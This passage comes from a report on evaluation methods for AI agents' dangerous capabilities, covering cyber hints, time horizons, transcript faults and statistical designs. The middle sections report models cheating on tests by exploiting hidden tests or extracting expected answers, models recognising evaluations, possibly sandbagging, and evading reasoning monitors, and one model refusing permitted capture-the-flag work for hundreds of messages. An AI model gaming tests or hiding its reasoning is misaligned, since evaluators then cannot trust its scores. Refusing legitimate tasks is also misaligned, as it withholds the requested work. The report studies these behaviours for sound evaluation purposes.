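Some of the gain may come from hints shortening the search and leaving more steps for the attack, since agents had 150 steps for each web task and 500 for each network task. A higher step limit might have produced part of the same improvement. Repeated attempts did produce part of it. With no hints, GPT-5.5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 43.9% of the network tasks, close to its average of 46.3% with full hints.

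Agents also did better with more information on other cyber benchmarks. In *CyberGym* (2025), an agent has to produce an input that crashes a vulnerable program but not the repaired version. An agent using GPT-4.1 succeeded much more often when it was given richer information. *BountyBench* (2025) tested eight agents on detecting vulnerabilities in real software. When the agents had no information about the vulnerability, the confidence intervals for six of their success rates included zero. When they were given its general category and the title of the original vulnerability report, all eight had success rates clearly above zero. An evaluator who tested the agents only without this information might have concluded that most of them could not detect vulnerabilities at all.

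The largest relative effect comes from a long autonomous task in *Memphis* (2026). An agent in a simulation tries to get as many lamps made as it can, a task based on another AI agent's attempt to do this in the real world. When the agent was told where to buy parts, who could wire them, and that phone stands worked well but were scarce, the average for a model called Sol rose from 1.0 to 9.2 lamps per trial. Each average covers only five random starting conditions, but the 95% intervals (0.0 to 2.6 and 7.4 to 11.2) are far apart, and Sol did better with this information in every starting condition.

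Part of the difference came from one mistake. Without the hint, Sol rejected folding stands as too expensive because it compared their price with the price of an electrical part instead of with its budget.

In biology, the DNA and RNA tasks of Wiedmann and colleagues show that instructions for using a specialist model can matter a great deal. This is only indirect evidence about dangerous capabilities, because neither task would help someone cause harm.

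### When a hint does part of the task

Some information helps an agent show what it can do, while other information replaces part of what the test was meant to measure. In the galaxy task, the loading instructions included a warning that a software fault makes the specialist model crash when it receives a single image. Failing for this reason is little evidence of an agent's scientific ability, so the warning removes what METR calls a spurious failure. The recipe explained how to prepare the images. Working that out was the main challenge, so an agent that succeeds with the recipe has shown that it can follow instructions, but not that it can work out the preparation itself.

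Which information a test should give the agent depends on who would use the agent and what they would know. In *CyberGym*, the main setting provides the program's source code and a description of the fault. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) uses this setting because it resembles the position of a developer with a bug report, and argues that the levels providing more information leak parts of the solution. One of those levels includes the repair, which would give away much of the answer if the test is meant to represent an attacker looking for an unknown vulnerability. But software companies often publish repairs before all their customers have installed them, and an attacker could study a published repair to break into the remaining machines. A test of that threat would understate the risk if it left out the repair.

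The same reasoning applies to *Memphis*. If the concern is an agent that operates without human help, the result without the hint is the relevant one. If a person might give the agent local knowledge and then leave it to work, the result with the hint is closer to the real threat. The gap between the two results also shows how much a little human help could add.

An evaluator can report scores at several hint levels instead of choosing one. GPT-5.5's web success rate without hints was about half its rate with full hints (16.1% against 33.0%). If the hints only removed the need to search, the agent would be finding about half of the vulnerabilities it could exploit. This estimate is rough because the hints also revealed the type of vulnerability and saved steps. Comparing the scores still distinguishes a model that can't carry out an attack from one that can't find a target, a weakness that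 someone with a list of vulnerable pages could make up for.

If a hint is good, failure with it is usually stronger evidence of inability than failure without it, because the agent had less left to do. But on the astronomy questions, detailed instructions for running the specialist lowered accuracy from about 71% to 62%, probably because they encouraged agents to rely on the weaker model. A test with hints therefore does not always give an upper bound on what the agent can do, and evaluators need the result without hints to notice when a hint has lowered performance.

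## How much do scoring rules, technical faults and analysis choices matter?

A measured capability can change even after the agent has finished its work. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks and got three very different results from the same runs, depending only on how it counted the runs in which the model had cheated.

### How METR fits a time horizon

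METR reports its results as time horizons, a measure AISI also uses for its cyber tasks. The version METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) uses a 50% success threshold. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon refers to the time a human would need, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete.

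The current suite has about 230 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It is mostly a test of general technical ability, but METR uses the results to help judge dangers such as fully automated AI research. To find the length of a task, METR pays professionals to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where there are no reliable times, it uses estimates. Each agent attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

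*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time *t*, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *β* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). If *h* is 12 hours, the 80% horizon is 3 hours when *β* is 1 and about 1 hour 10 minutes when *β* is 0.6.

### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR counts a run as cheating if the model raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Sol's detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model METR had tested with its ReAct scaffold.

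| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | |

Suppose that in 100 runs an agent succeeds without cheating in 40, cheats in 30 and fails in 30. The success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator discards those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The differences are much larger for a time horizon, the task length at which the agent's success curve crosses 50%, because that point may lie beyond the longest task in the suite.

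METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved those tasks honestly, which the runs don't show. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several informative long tasks, so the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time human work. Counting the cheating runs as successes gives the model credit for work it did not do and produces a figure far outside the range the suite can measure. The suite has no task longer than 30 hours, and METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable.

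METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models, but it based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The appropriate scoring rule also depends on which danger is being tested. Reading the hidden tests is little evidence of whether a model can write useful software, but finding and exploiting a flaw in the test environment is some evidence of hacking ability.

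Set-up factors can also change how much a model cheats. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of a task can have this effect. If a new prompt makes a model cheat less, the model's score may rise under one scoring rule and fall under another.

The choice of rule also affects some models much more than others. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had an 11% probability of cheating on CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, while Grok had a 78% probability. These rates depend on the test. The security company Gray Swan measured 4.1% for the same Claude model in its own scenarios, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

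### Choices in the analysis

Cheating is not the only reason a time horizon can change without any new runs. Until 3 March 2026, METR's calculation included a penalty that pulled *β* towards zero and made every curve too flat. For the strongest models, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Correcting this mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In an analysis published later that month, METR (2026) tested how much other choices mattered:

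| Change in the analysis | Effect on the 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Use another plausible curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6; usually within 5–10% for other models |
| Cap task lengths at eight hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
| Adjust for errors in task lengths | About 30% lower for leading models, with anything from 0% to 60% possible |

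Passing more tasks can shorten a model's horizon. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the original curve, which moved its 50% point to longer tasks. The suite has too few long tasks to correct the curve at the long end.

A few tasks can also have a large influence. Removing the public tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had scored highly on a handful of machine-learning tasks among them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on these tasks, and METR suspects that the drop reflects the noise in a small set of tasks.

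The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Most of METR's alternative analyses lower the horizon, but *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reports that it rises by 28–47% when failed human attempts count as evidence that a task is longer. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the estimated pace of progress is less sensitive to these choices than any one model's horizon.

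Changing the tasks has a larger effect. When METR moved to its current suite and new testing software in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% (METR, 2026). Its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

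Equal multiples of a time horizon don't always represent equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for AI barely rose with task length, but it rose steadily outside that range. Raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A new scaffold that raises a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes may have increased its success rates only modestly.

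An evaluator who compares two configurations can avoid most of these problems by comparing success rates on the same tasks. Errors in the human completion times don't affect this comparison, and it doesn't require fitting a curve. A time horizon expresses the result in terms of human working time, but it has a large error when it is close to the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

### Faults in 6,390 transcripts

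In a dangerous-capability test, technical faults and refusals can look like inability. AISI studied this by running nine models ten times on each of its 71 capture-the-flag tasks, which produced 6,390 transcripts. The models came from two anonymous developers, A and B, and were publicly released between February 2024 and May 2025. All used a ReAct scaffold with a budget of 2.5 million tokens.

Researchers first read failed runs from ten tasks. They then measured the length of every transcript, the types of message in it and the tools the agent called. Finally, they searched for particular phrases and used a language model, GPT-4.1, to check individual messages in a sample of runs for statements such as a refusal or a request for help. Checking ten failed runs from each model for one kind of statement cost about £30.

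| Problem | Where AISI found it | Possible effect on the capability estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Outright refusals | 30% of transcripts for model B4 and 10% for B5 | Too low, because the model did not try |
| Usage-policy warnings | 31% of transcripts for B5 | Too low if the developer's filter stopped the work |
| Giving up or asking the user for help | 20–60% of messages from B1, B2 and B3 in a sample of unsolved tasks | Too low if a better prompt would keep the agent working |
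| Messages without a tool call | Over a quarter of messages from B1, B2 and B3 | Too low, because reminders to continue use up tokens and context |
| Reasoning mode hardly used | A3 and A4, although AISI had set reasoning to high | Wrong label, because the runs don't show what high reasoning can achieve |

In about 30% of its runs, B4 refused almost continuously for around 800 messages. It usually wrote the refusal into the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 runs. The software handled tool calls correctly, with negligible format errors, so someone who checked only for crashes would have missed the problem.

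The effect of refusals depends on whether they are spread randomly across runs or concentrated on particular tasks. Suppose a model solves a task in 30% of the runs in which it tries. Over ten runs, it has a 97% chance of at least one success. If it also refuses a random 30% of the time, that chance falls only to 91%. But if it refuses every run on three tasks out of ten, those three count as unsolved however many runs the evaluator adds. At least some of B4's refusals were concentrated on particular tasks. On 7 of 10 tasks that no model solved, B4 almost never used the command line or Python.

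AISI can't tell from these data whether the models would have solved more tasks without the refusals and tool problems. Giving up is especially hard to interpret, because an agent may stop when it has run out of ideas. The newest models, A4 and B5, triggered almost none of the message checks in the sampled runs, but the phrase search found B5's refusals and policy warnings, which is a good reason to use more than one method.

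Faults can also imitate a set-up effect. If two scaffolds each have a true success rate of 50%, but a software error makes 20% of the runs fail in one of them, the evaluator will see 50% and 40%. The software defect in Starace's study of GAIA was this kind of fault, because it affected only Claude models in the two structured scaffolds. An error that affects both scaffolds equally hides part of any real difference between them. If 20% of all runs fail for an unrelated reason, a true gap of 30 points shrinks to 24. If a setting never takes effect, as with the reasoning mode of A3 and A4, a comparison will show no influence even if the setting would matter when working properly.

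### Partial credit and full completion

An evaluator can score a long attack by whether the agent finishes it or, as on AISI's cyber range, by the share of milestones it reaches. Suppose the agent must complete 32 steps in order and has the same chance of succeeding at each one:

| Chance of success per step | Average share of steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27% | 3% |
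| 95% | 48% | 19% |
| 98% | 73% | 52% |

A scaffold that raises the chance of completing each step from 90% to 95% adds 21 points under partial credit and 16 under full completion. Raising it from 95% to 98% adds 25 points under partial credit and 33 under full completion. Partial credit is better for comparing set-ups when agents rarely finish, because it can give points for progress that full completion would score as zero. Full completion is usually closer to measuring harm, because an attacker who stops halfway may gain nothing. But some partial attacks are harmful, such as one that steals passwords before it fails.

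Partial credit also depends on how the evaluator divides the task. If half the milestones involve finding machines on the network, a network-scanning tool will appear very valuable even if no agent gets beyond that stage. Reporting both scores, along with the stage at which runs fail, avoids this problem.

An automatic test can also accept work that a person would reject. METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of using an automatic test. The two methods usually give similar results on a cyber task with a hidden flag. The choice matters more when an agent writes a biological protocol or research code, because an answer can satisfy every item on a checklist and still not work.

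### Errors by language-model graders

Let *f* be the share of correct answers that a language-model grader rejects and *g* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If the true success rate is *p*, the expected observed rate is

*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*g*

Suppose *f* is 10% and *g* is 5%. If a better scaffold raises the true success rate from 20% to 60%, the observed rate rises from 22% to 56%, a gain of 34 points instead of 40. Grader error is more serious when successes are rare. If the true rate were 1%, the observed rate would be about 6%, and most of the apparent successes would be false. Repeated attempts add to the problem, as on HealthBench. If the grader's errors are independent, it has a 40% chance of accepting at least one of ten wrong answers.

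These calculations assume that the grader makes the same errors in every configuration. If it scores long answers more leniently, a scaffold that produces longer answers will seem better than it is. To check for this, people can grade a random sample of answers from each configuration without knowing which configuration produced them, and the evaluator can then calculate *f* and *g* separately for each configuration.

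Grading is likely to be least reliable for open-ended work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published in November, reports new measurements. Some of the new tasks require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. In another, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. A model that grades such work poorly can't replace human judges.

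AISI's checks of its transcripts also relied on a language model, GPT-4.1, which was more reliable when reading one message at a time than a whole transcript. AISI checked only some of the labels by hand and says a statistical validation would have been better.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may deliberately do worse or behave more cautiously. Changing the prompt or scaffold could then affect how realistic the test seems, so the evaluator would not know whether a different score came from the model's ability or its willingness. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests.

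A model's written reasoning can help show whether it is strategically underperforming. In METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be doing this. The evidence is weaker if models learn to keep thoughts about underperforming out of their written reasoning.

### Telling a set-up effect from a fault

When two configurations give very different scores, an evaluator can investigate the difference before attributing it to the set-up:

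1. **Read transcripts from the best and worst configurations.** Tasks that one solves and the other fails are the most informative for finding a cause. A random sample is also necessary to estimate how common each problem is. If 30 random transcripts contain no fault, the true rate could still be almost 10%. The successful runs need reading too, since cheating and grading errors can raise a score.
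2. **Classify each failure.** Useful categories include refusal, software error, giving up, an exhausted budget, a grading error and a real mistake by the agent. It helps if the reader doesn't know which configuration produced the transcript, although the scaffold's messages may reveal it.
3. **Check that the settings took effect.** Token counts show whether the model used its reasoning mode, and tool logs show whether it used the tools it was given.
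4. **Repair the fault in both configurations.** Fixing only the weaker one would change the comparison. If a repair gives the agent extra help, such as a hint about the task, it is a new set-up factor and needs its own comparison.
5. **Rerun both configurations in full.** Repeating only the failed runs gives them a second chance. A configuration with a true success rate of 40% would appear to reach 64% after one round of such repeats. If a full rerun is too expensive, the evaluator can rerun every run affected by the fault, including any that succeeded.

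Suppose the best configuration succeeds in 60 of 100 runs and the worst in 35, and the transcripts show that a tool timed out in 20 of the worst configuration's runs. After the tool is fixed, the success rates in fresh runs are 60% and 46%. The gap has fallen from 25 points to 14, but its standard error is about 7 points, so the evaluator would need several hundred more runs to estimate the remaining set-up effect with much precision.

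## How can influence be estimated from a few expensive runs?

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new scaffold raises a success rate of about 50% by 10 points. By convention, the experiment should have at most a 5% chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist, and an 80% chance of finding one that does (its power). If all runs are independent, the number of runs per configuration is

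*N* = 7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *δ*²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates, *δ* is the difference between them, and 7.85 follows from the two error rates. Each variance is close to 0.25, so the comparison needs roughly 390 runs per configuration, or 780 in total. At about $10 per run, AISI's average with a cap of 50 million tokens, it costs about $7,800. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about four times as many runs.

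### Running both configurations on the same tasks

Some of the variation between runs arises because some tasks are easier than others. If both configurations attempt the same tasks, most of this variation cancels out of the difference between them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of tasks such a paired comparison needs. With *k* runs of each task in each configuration, it is

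*n* = 7.85 × (*ω*² + *σ*²₁/*k* + *σ*²₂/*k*) / *δ*²

The terms *σ*²₁ and *σ*²₂ are the run-to-run variances of the two configurations. The term *ω*² measures how much the true difference between the configurations varies from task to task. It is zero if the new scaffold helps equally on every task.

Suppose the variance of 0.25 consists of 0.10 from differences between tasks and 0.15 from run-to-run noise, and the tasks' success rates in the two configurations have a correlation of 0.9. Then *ω*² is 0.02, and the comparison needs about 250 tasks with one run each per configuration, down from 390 without pairing. The remaining variance, which pairing can't remove, is mostly run-to-run noise.

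Pairing saves more when an evaluator has few tasks and repeats each one. With AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks and five runs of each, a paired comparison under these assumptions could detect a difference of about 9 points, while two configurations tested on separate sets of 71 tasks would have to differ by 17 points. To get this benefit, the evaluator has to analyse the difference on each task rather than compare the two averages with the formula for independent samples.

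Pairing helps less when changing the scaffold changes which tasks the agent can solve. If the correlation in the example were 0.5, the comparison would need about 310 tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* found signs of this effect of scaffolds in its leaderboards for general agent benchmarks, where it estimated an 84% probability that task-specific effects varied more between scaffolds than between models.

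Miller recommends that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which detecting a 3-point difference takes 969. The example contains a small error. With the variances and correlation he assumes, *ω*² is 1/12 rather than 1/9, so about 730 questions are enough. Most agent suites contain far fewer questions than either figure.

### More tasks or more repeats

For a single configuration, the standard error of the average score over *n* tasks with *k* runs each is

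√(*σ*²(task)/*n* + *σ*²(run)/(*nk*))

Repeating tasks reduces only the second term, while adding tasks reduces both. The table shows two ways to allocate 500 runs when both variances are 0.10. The last column gives the error of a paired difference between two configurations with a correlation of 0.9, which requires 500 runs of each configuration.

| | One configuration, new tasks | One configuration, fixed tasks | Paired difference, new tasks |
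|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, five runs each | 3.5 points | 1.4 points | 2.4 points |
| 500 tasks, one run each | 2.0 points | 1.4 points | 2.1 points |

The "new tasks" columns treat the suite as a sample from a larger population, such as all hacking tasks of a certain kind. If the evaluator only wants to know the average score on these particular tasks, the task set is fixed, the first term disappears, and only the total number of runs matters. A fixed set is reasonable when the tasks are themselves the threats of interest, but the smaller error applies only to claims about those tasks. For example, repeated runs on one cyber range can show whether a scaffold helps on that range, but not whether it helps on others.

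Using many tasks matters less when estimating a paired difference, because pairing cancels most of the variation between tasks. This helps because long agent tasks are expensive to build. Repeating runs on the same task also shows how often the agent solves it and how much the results vary from run to run.

Miller suggests repeating each task until *σ*²(run)/*k* is much smaller than *σ*²(task). If task success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, running every task twice instead of once cuts the variance of the average by a third. Running every task four times cuts it by half, and more runs can never cut it by more than two-thirds.

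The maintainers of a public collection of evaluations for Inspect estimate the two variances from a pilot of 100 items, each run ten times (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025, *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*). The variance among the 100 item averages slightly overstates *σ*²(task) because it includes a tenth of the run-to-run variance, which the evaluator should subtract. At $10 per run, such a pilot would cost $10,000, so for long tasks it is cheaper to take the variances from earlier tests on the same suite.

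Miller advises against lowering the temperature as a cheaper way to reduce noise. In his example of true-or-false questions with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, a temperature of zero makes the model always right on half of the questions and always wrong on the rest. This removes the noise, but it triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeats can no longer reduce the variance.

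### Standard errors for grouped runs

Treating five runs of the same task as five independent results makes a measurement look more precise than it is. In the table's first row, an evaluator who treated all 500 runs as independent would report a standard error of 2.0 points for new tasks, which is 42% smaller than the correct 3.5. Errors of this size seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

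Tasks can form groups as well, for example when several flags sit on the same vulnerable machine. A clustered standard error allows for this by adding up how far the scores within each group move together:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*sⱼ* − *s̄*)

SE is the ordinary standard error, *sᵢ* and *sⱼ* are the scores of two different tasks, *s̄* is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of tasks in the same group. Miller found that the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on reading-comprehension questions that shared passages, and 1.88 times on mathematics questions translated into ten languages.

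The formula becomes unreliable, and usually too optimistic, when there are only a few groups. A suite of 71 tasks built on six machines has closer to six independent observations than 71. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), the software reports no statistics for samples of fewer than 15 items.

Alternatively, the bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing data and recalculating the score. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer, and warns that resampling single runs greatly understates the uncertainty. It instead samples scenarios first, then configurations within each scenario, then runs within each configuration.

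The evaluator may not know which tasks belong together. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn and Gray group prompts by the similarity of their numerical representations, then use a statistical model to correct for the dependence. On benchmarks of resistance to attack, the method reduced the average error by 4% to 73%. Text similarity may be a poor guide for grouping capture-the-flag tasks, because two tasks with similar descriptions can need quite different exploits.

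### Varying several factors in the same runs

So far, each run has been used in only one comparison. In a full factorial design, which tests every combination of settings, every run helps estimate the effect of every factor. Seven factors with two settings each give 128 configurations, and each factor's main effect is estimated by comparing the 64 configurations that use one setting with the 64 that use the other.

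A fractional factorial design tests a chosen subset of the possible configurations. The evaluator codes the two settings of each factor as −1 and +1. A 16-configuration design includes every combination of the first four factors (*A* to *D*) and sets the other three by multiplying the codes: *E* = *ABC*, *F* = *BCD* and *G* = *ACD*. An eight-configuration design includes every combination of the first three factors and sets *D* = *AB*, *E* = *AC*, *F* = *BC* and *G* = *ABC*.

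The table assumes one run of each of 71 tasks in every configuration, a run-to-run variance of 0.15 and a fixed task set.

| Design | Configurations | Runs | Standard error of each effect | What can distort the main effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full factorial | 128 | 9,088 | 0.8 points | No interaction |
| Fractional, 16 | 16 | 1,136 | 2.3 points | Interactions of three or more factors |
| Fractional, 8 | 8 | 568 | 3.3 points | Interactions of two or more factors |
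| One factor at a time | 8 | 568 | 6.5 points | Measures effects only at the baseline |

The eight-configuration design uses as many runs as changing one factor at a time but estimates each effect with half the error. It compares 284 runs with 284 others for each effect, while the one-at-a-time method compares 71 with 71.

But the eight-configuration design is risky when two factors interact strongly. In the earlier invented example, both scaffolds had a solve rate of 20% at the small token budget, while at the large budget the simple scaffold reached 30% and the structured one 70%. Let *A* be the scaffold, *B* the budget and *D* a prompt change that has no effect. Because *D* = *AB*, the new prompt appears only with the simple scaffold and small budget (20%) or the structured scaffold and large budget (70%). The old prompt appears only in the other two combinations (20% and 30%). The new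 prompt therefore averages 45% and the old one 25%, so the change seems to add 20 points, as much as the scaffold's main effect. An interaction in the other direction could hide the benefit of a prompt that works.

A design with 16 configurations separates the main effects from all 21 two-factor interactions. The interactions are still mixed with one another in seven groups of three, so the evaluator may see that a group has a large effect without knowing which pair of factors is responsible. A good compromise is to start with the eight-configuration design and, if the results look important, add the same eight configurations with every setting reversed. The combined 16 configurations provide the same separation.

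The main advantage of testing fewer configurations is that there are fewer to build and debug, but each run is no more informative. An evaluator could spread 1,136 runs over all 128 configurations, about nine in each on a balanced mix of tasks, and estimate the main effects almost as precisely as with 16 configurations. If switching a factor only means changing a line in a settings file, spreading the runs out is often better, because the interactions between factors can then be estimated separately. If the agent doesn't know its token budget, the evaluator can also halve the number of combinations by leaving the budget out of the design, since one long run shows the result at every smaller budget.

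### How strong interactions are in practice

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five scaffold components: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. It used two general benchmarks, HotpotQA (questions that need facts from several documents) and GSM8K (school mathematics), and its main model was the small Llama-3.1-8B.

On HotpotQA, an equation with only the five main effects explained 91.6% of the variance among the 32 average scores, and 87.2% when Liu predicted each configuration's score from the other 31. Adding all ten two-factor interactions raised the variance explained to 93.7% but lowered it to 74.8% for the held-out predictions, because the larger equation has 16 coefficients and only 32 scores to estimate them from. Liu concludes that the effects are mostly additive.

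The additive equation's good fit is weaker evidence against interactions than it seems, because one component, tools, dominates the results. Scores averaged 0.204 with tools and 0.043 without, so the equation would fit fairly well even if the other four components interacted strongly. Some other results suggest interactions. Adding reflection to tools lowered the HotpotQA score by 7 points with the 8B model but raised it by 7 points with the 70B model. Both comparisons rest on a single pass through 100 questions, so part of the reversal may be noise.

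Liu ran some of the configurations through HotpotQA ten times, including the first pass, and the results were noisy. The combination of planning, tools, structured reasoning and reflection had the third-highest score in the first pass, at 0.254, but its average over all ten passes was 0.170, the lowest of the 11 configurations listed. A factorial design can therefore have far too few runs to identify the best configuration, even if it measures main effects well because each one averages over many configurations.

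### Screening many factors

When there are too many candidate factors even for a fractional design with clear main effects, an evaluator can first screen for the few that matter. *TCARD* (2026) screened 15 optional additions to a prompt, such as a role for the model or a request to check its answer. Each prompt contained exactly three additions, and the experiment tested 21 of the 455 possible combinations. It used the same 200 school mathematics problems for every prompt, so differences between the scores came only from the prompts. A design this small, with about 1.4 configurations per factor, can identify large main effects but provides little information about interactions.

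In Morris screening, the evaluator picks a random configuration and changes one factor at a time, keeping each change, until every factor has changed. With seven factors, this path takes eight configurations and gives one estimate of each factor's effect. The evaluator then repeats the process from other random starting points. A factor is important if its average effect is large. If its effect varies a lot between paths, the factor probably interacts with others or has a nonlinear effect.

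The method comes from computer simulations that give the same output every time, so it needs care with agents, whose results vary between runs. Each estimate compares only two configurations. If each is run once on 71 tasks, noise alone gives the difference a standard error of 6.5 points, so a factor with no effect would show an average absolute change of about 5 points. Its effect would also seem to vary between paths, as if it interacted with other factors. Averaging signed rather than absolute changes and subtracting the expected noise variance both help, but a factorial design makes better use of noisy runs when the factors have two settings.

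A Latin hypercube suits factors with many possible values, such as temperature or a time limit. To choose 16 configurations, the evaluator divides each factor's range into 16 equal intervals, picks one value from each interval, and combines the values of different factors at random. The 16 configurations cover 16 temperatures and 16 time limits, whereas a full grid of those values would need 256. For budgets that range from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, intervals that are equal on a logarithmic scale make more sense than intervals that are equal in tokens. Because no value appears twice, the evaluator has to fit a curve or an emulator to see each factor's effect.

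Estimating Sobol indices by sampling takes far more runs than any of these designs. The standard scheme that Mohammadi and colleagues describe draws two random sets of *N* configurations, then copies one factor at a time from the second set into the first. With *d* factors, this takes *N* × (*d* + 2) evaluations, and their four-factor example used 30,000. When every factor has two settings, an evaluator can instead calculate the indices from the average scores in a full factorial, after subtracting the noise.

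### Mixed-effects logistic regression

Once the runs are complete, a single regression can estimate all the effects together. For pass-or-fail results, the usual choice is mixed-effects logistic regression:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *β*₀ + Σ *βⱼxⱼ* + *γx*₁*x*₂ + *uₜ* + *wₜx*₁

Here *p* is the chance of success in one run, *xⱼ* is the setting of factor *j*, *βⱼ* is its effect on the log-odds, and *γ* is the interaction between the first two factors. For each task *t*, *uₜ* accounts for how easy the task is, and *wₜ* accounts for how much more or less the first factor helps on that task. The model is called "mixed" because it combines fixed effects, which are the same for every task, with random effects, which it treats as draws from a normal distribution. If the data included several AI models, the equation would need similar terms for each of them.

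Leaving out *wₜ* means assuming that a new scaffold changes the log-odds of every task by the same amount. If the effect varies between tasks, the estimate will look more precise than it is as a prediction for new tasks.

What the coefficients mean depends on how the evaluator codes the settings. If each factor's two settings are coded as 0 and 1 and the equation includes an interaction, *β*₁ is the effect of the first factor when the second is at 0, the same limited result that changing one factor at a time gives. Coding the settings as −½ and +½ makes *β*₁ the main effect on the log-odds scale.

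A coefficient of 0.8 multiplies the odds of success by about 2.2. This raises a 50% success rate to 69%, but a 5% success rate to only about 10%. To report an effect in percentage points, the evaluator can predict each task's success rate under both settings and average the differences.

A full analysis of seven factors and their 21 two-factor interactions also tests 28 effects, so some may appear significant by chance. If none were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level would be 76%. Choosing the main comparisons before the runs begin reduces this risk.

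### Hierarchical models and partial pooling

Ordinary logistic regression cannot give a finite estimate for a configuration that fails every run, because the best-fitting log-odds are minus infinity. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) introduced AISI's method and software package for evaluations with fewer than about 20 results per group. The package fits Bayesian hierarchical models, which combine the data with a stated prior (a range of plausible values for each quantity before the runs). These models give a probability distribution for every effect, and the prior keeps estimates finite even when there are no successes.

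Hierarchical models use partial pooling, which pulls the estimate for each group towards the average of all groups, and pulls hardest where there is least data. Suppose an evaluator compares two scaffolds on several categories of cyber task. The new scaffold adds 10 points on average, and its true effect varies between categories with a standard deviation of 8 points. In one category, the success rate rises from 30% to 70%. The pooled estimate is roughly

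*w* × 40 + (1 − *w*) × 10, where *w* = 8² / (8² + SE²)

| Runs per scaffold in the category | Observed gain | Standard error | Weight *w* | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 points | 20.5 points | 0.13 | 14 points |
| 200 | 40 points | 4.6 points | 0.75 | 33 points |

With ten runs, chance would produce most of a rise from 3 successes to 7, so the model moves the estimate most of the way back to 10, the average of the other categories. With 200 runs, the model gives the data more weight than that average.

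In tests for dangerous capabilities, partial pooling can shrink the most important result in the data, because a scaffold may really help with only one kind of attack. An evaluator should report the raw counts next to the pooled estimate and do more runs on any category that stands out. Using a distribution with heavier tails than the normal also keeps the estimate for a genuine outlier closer to its observed value.

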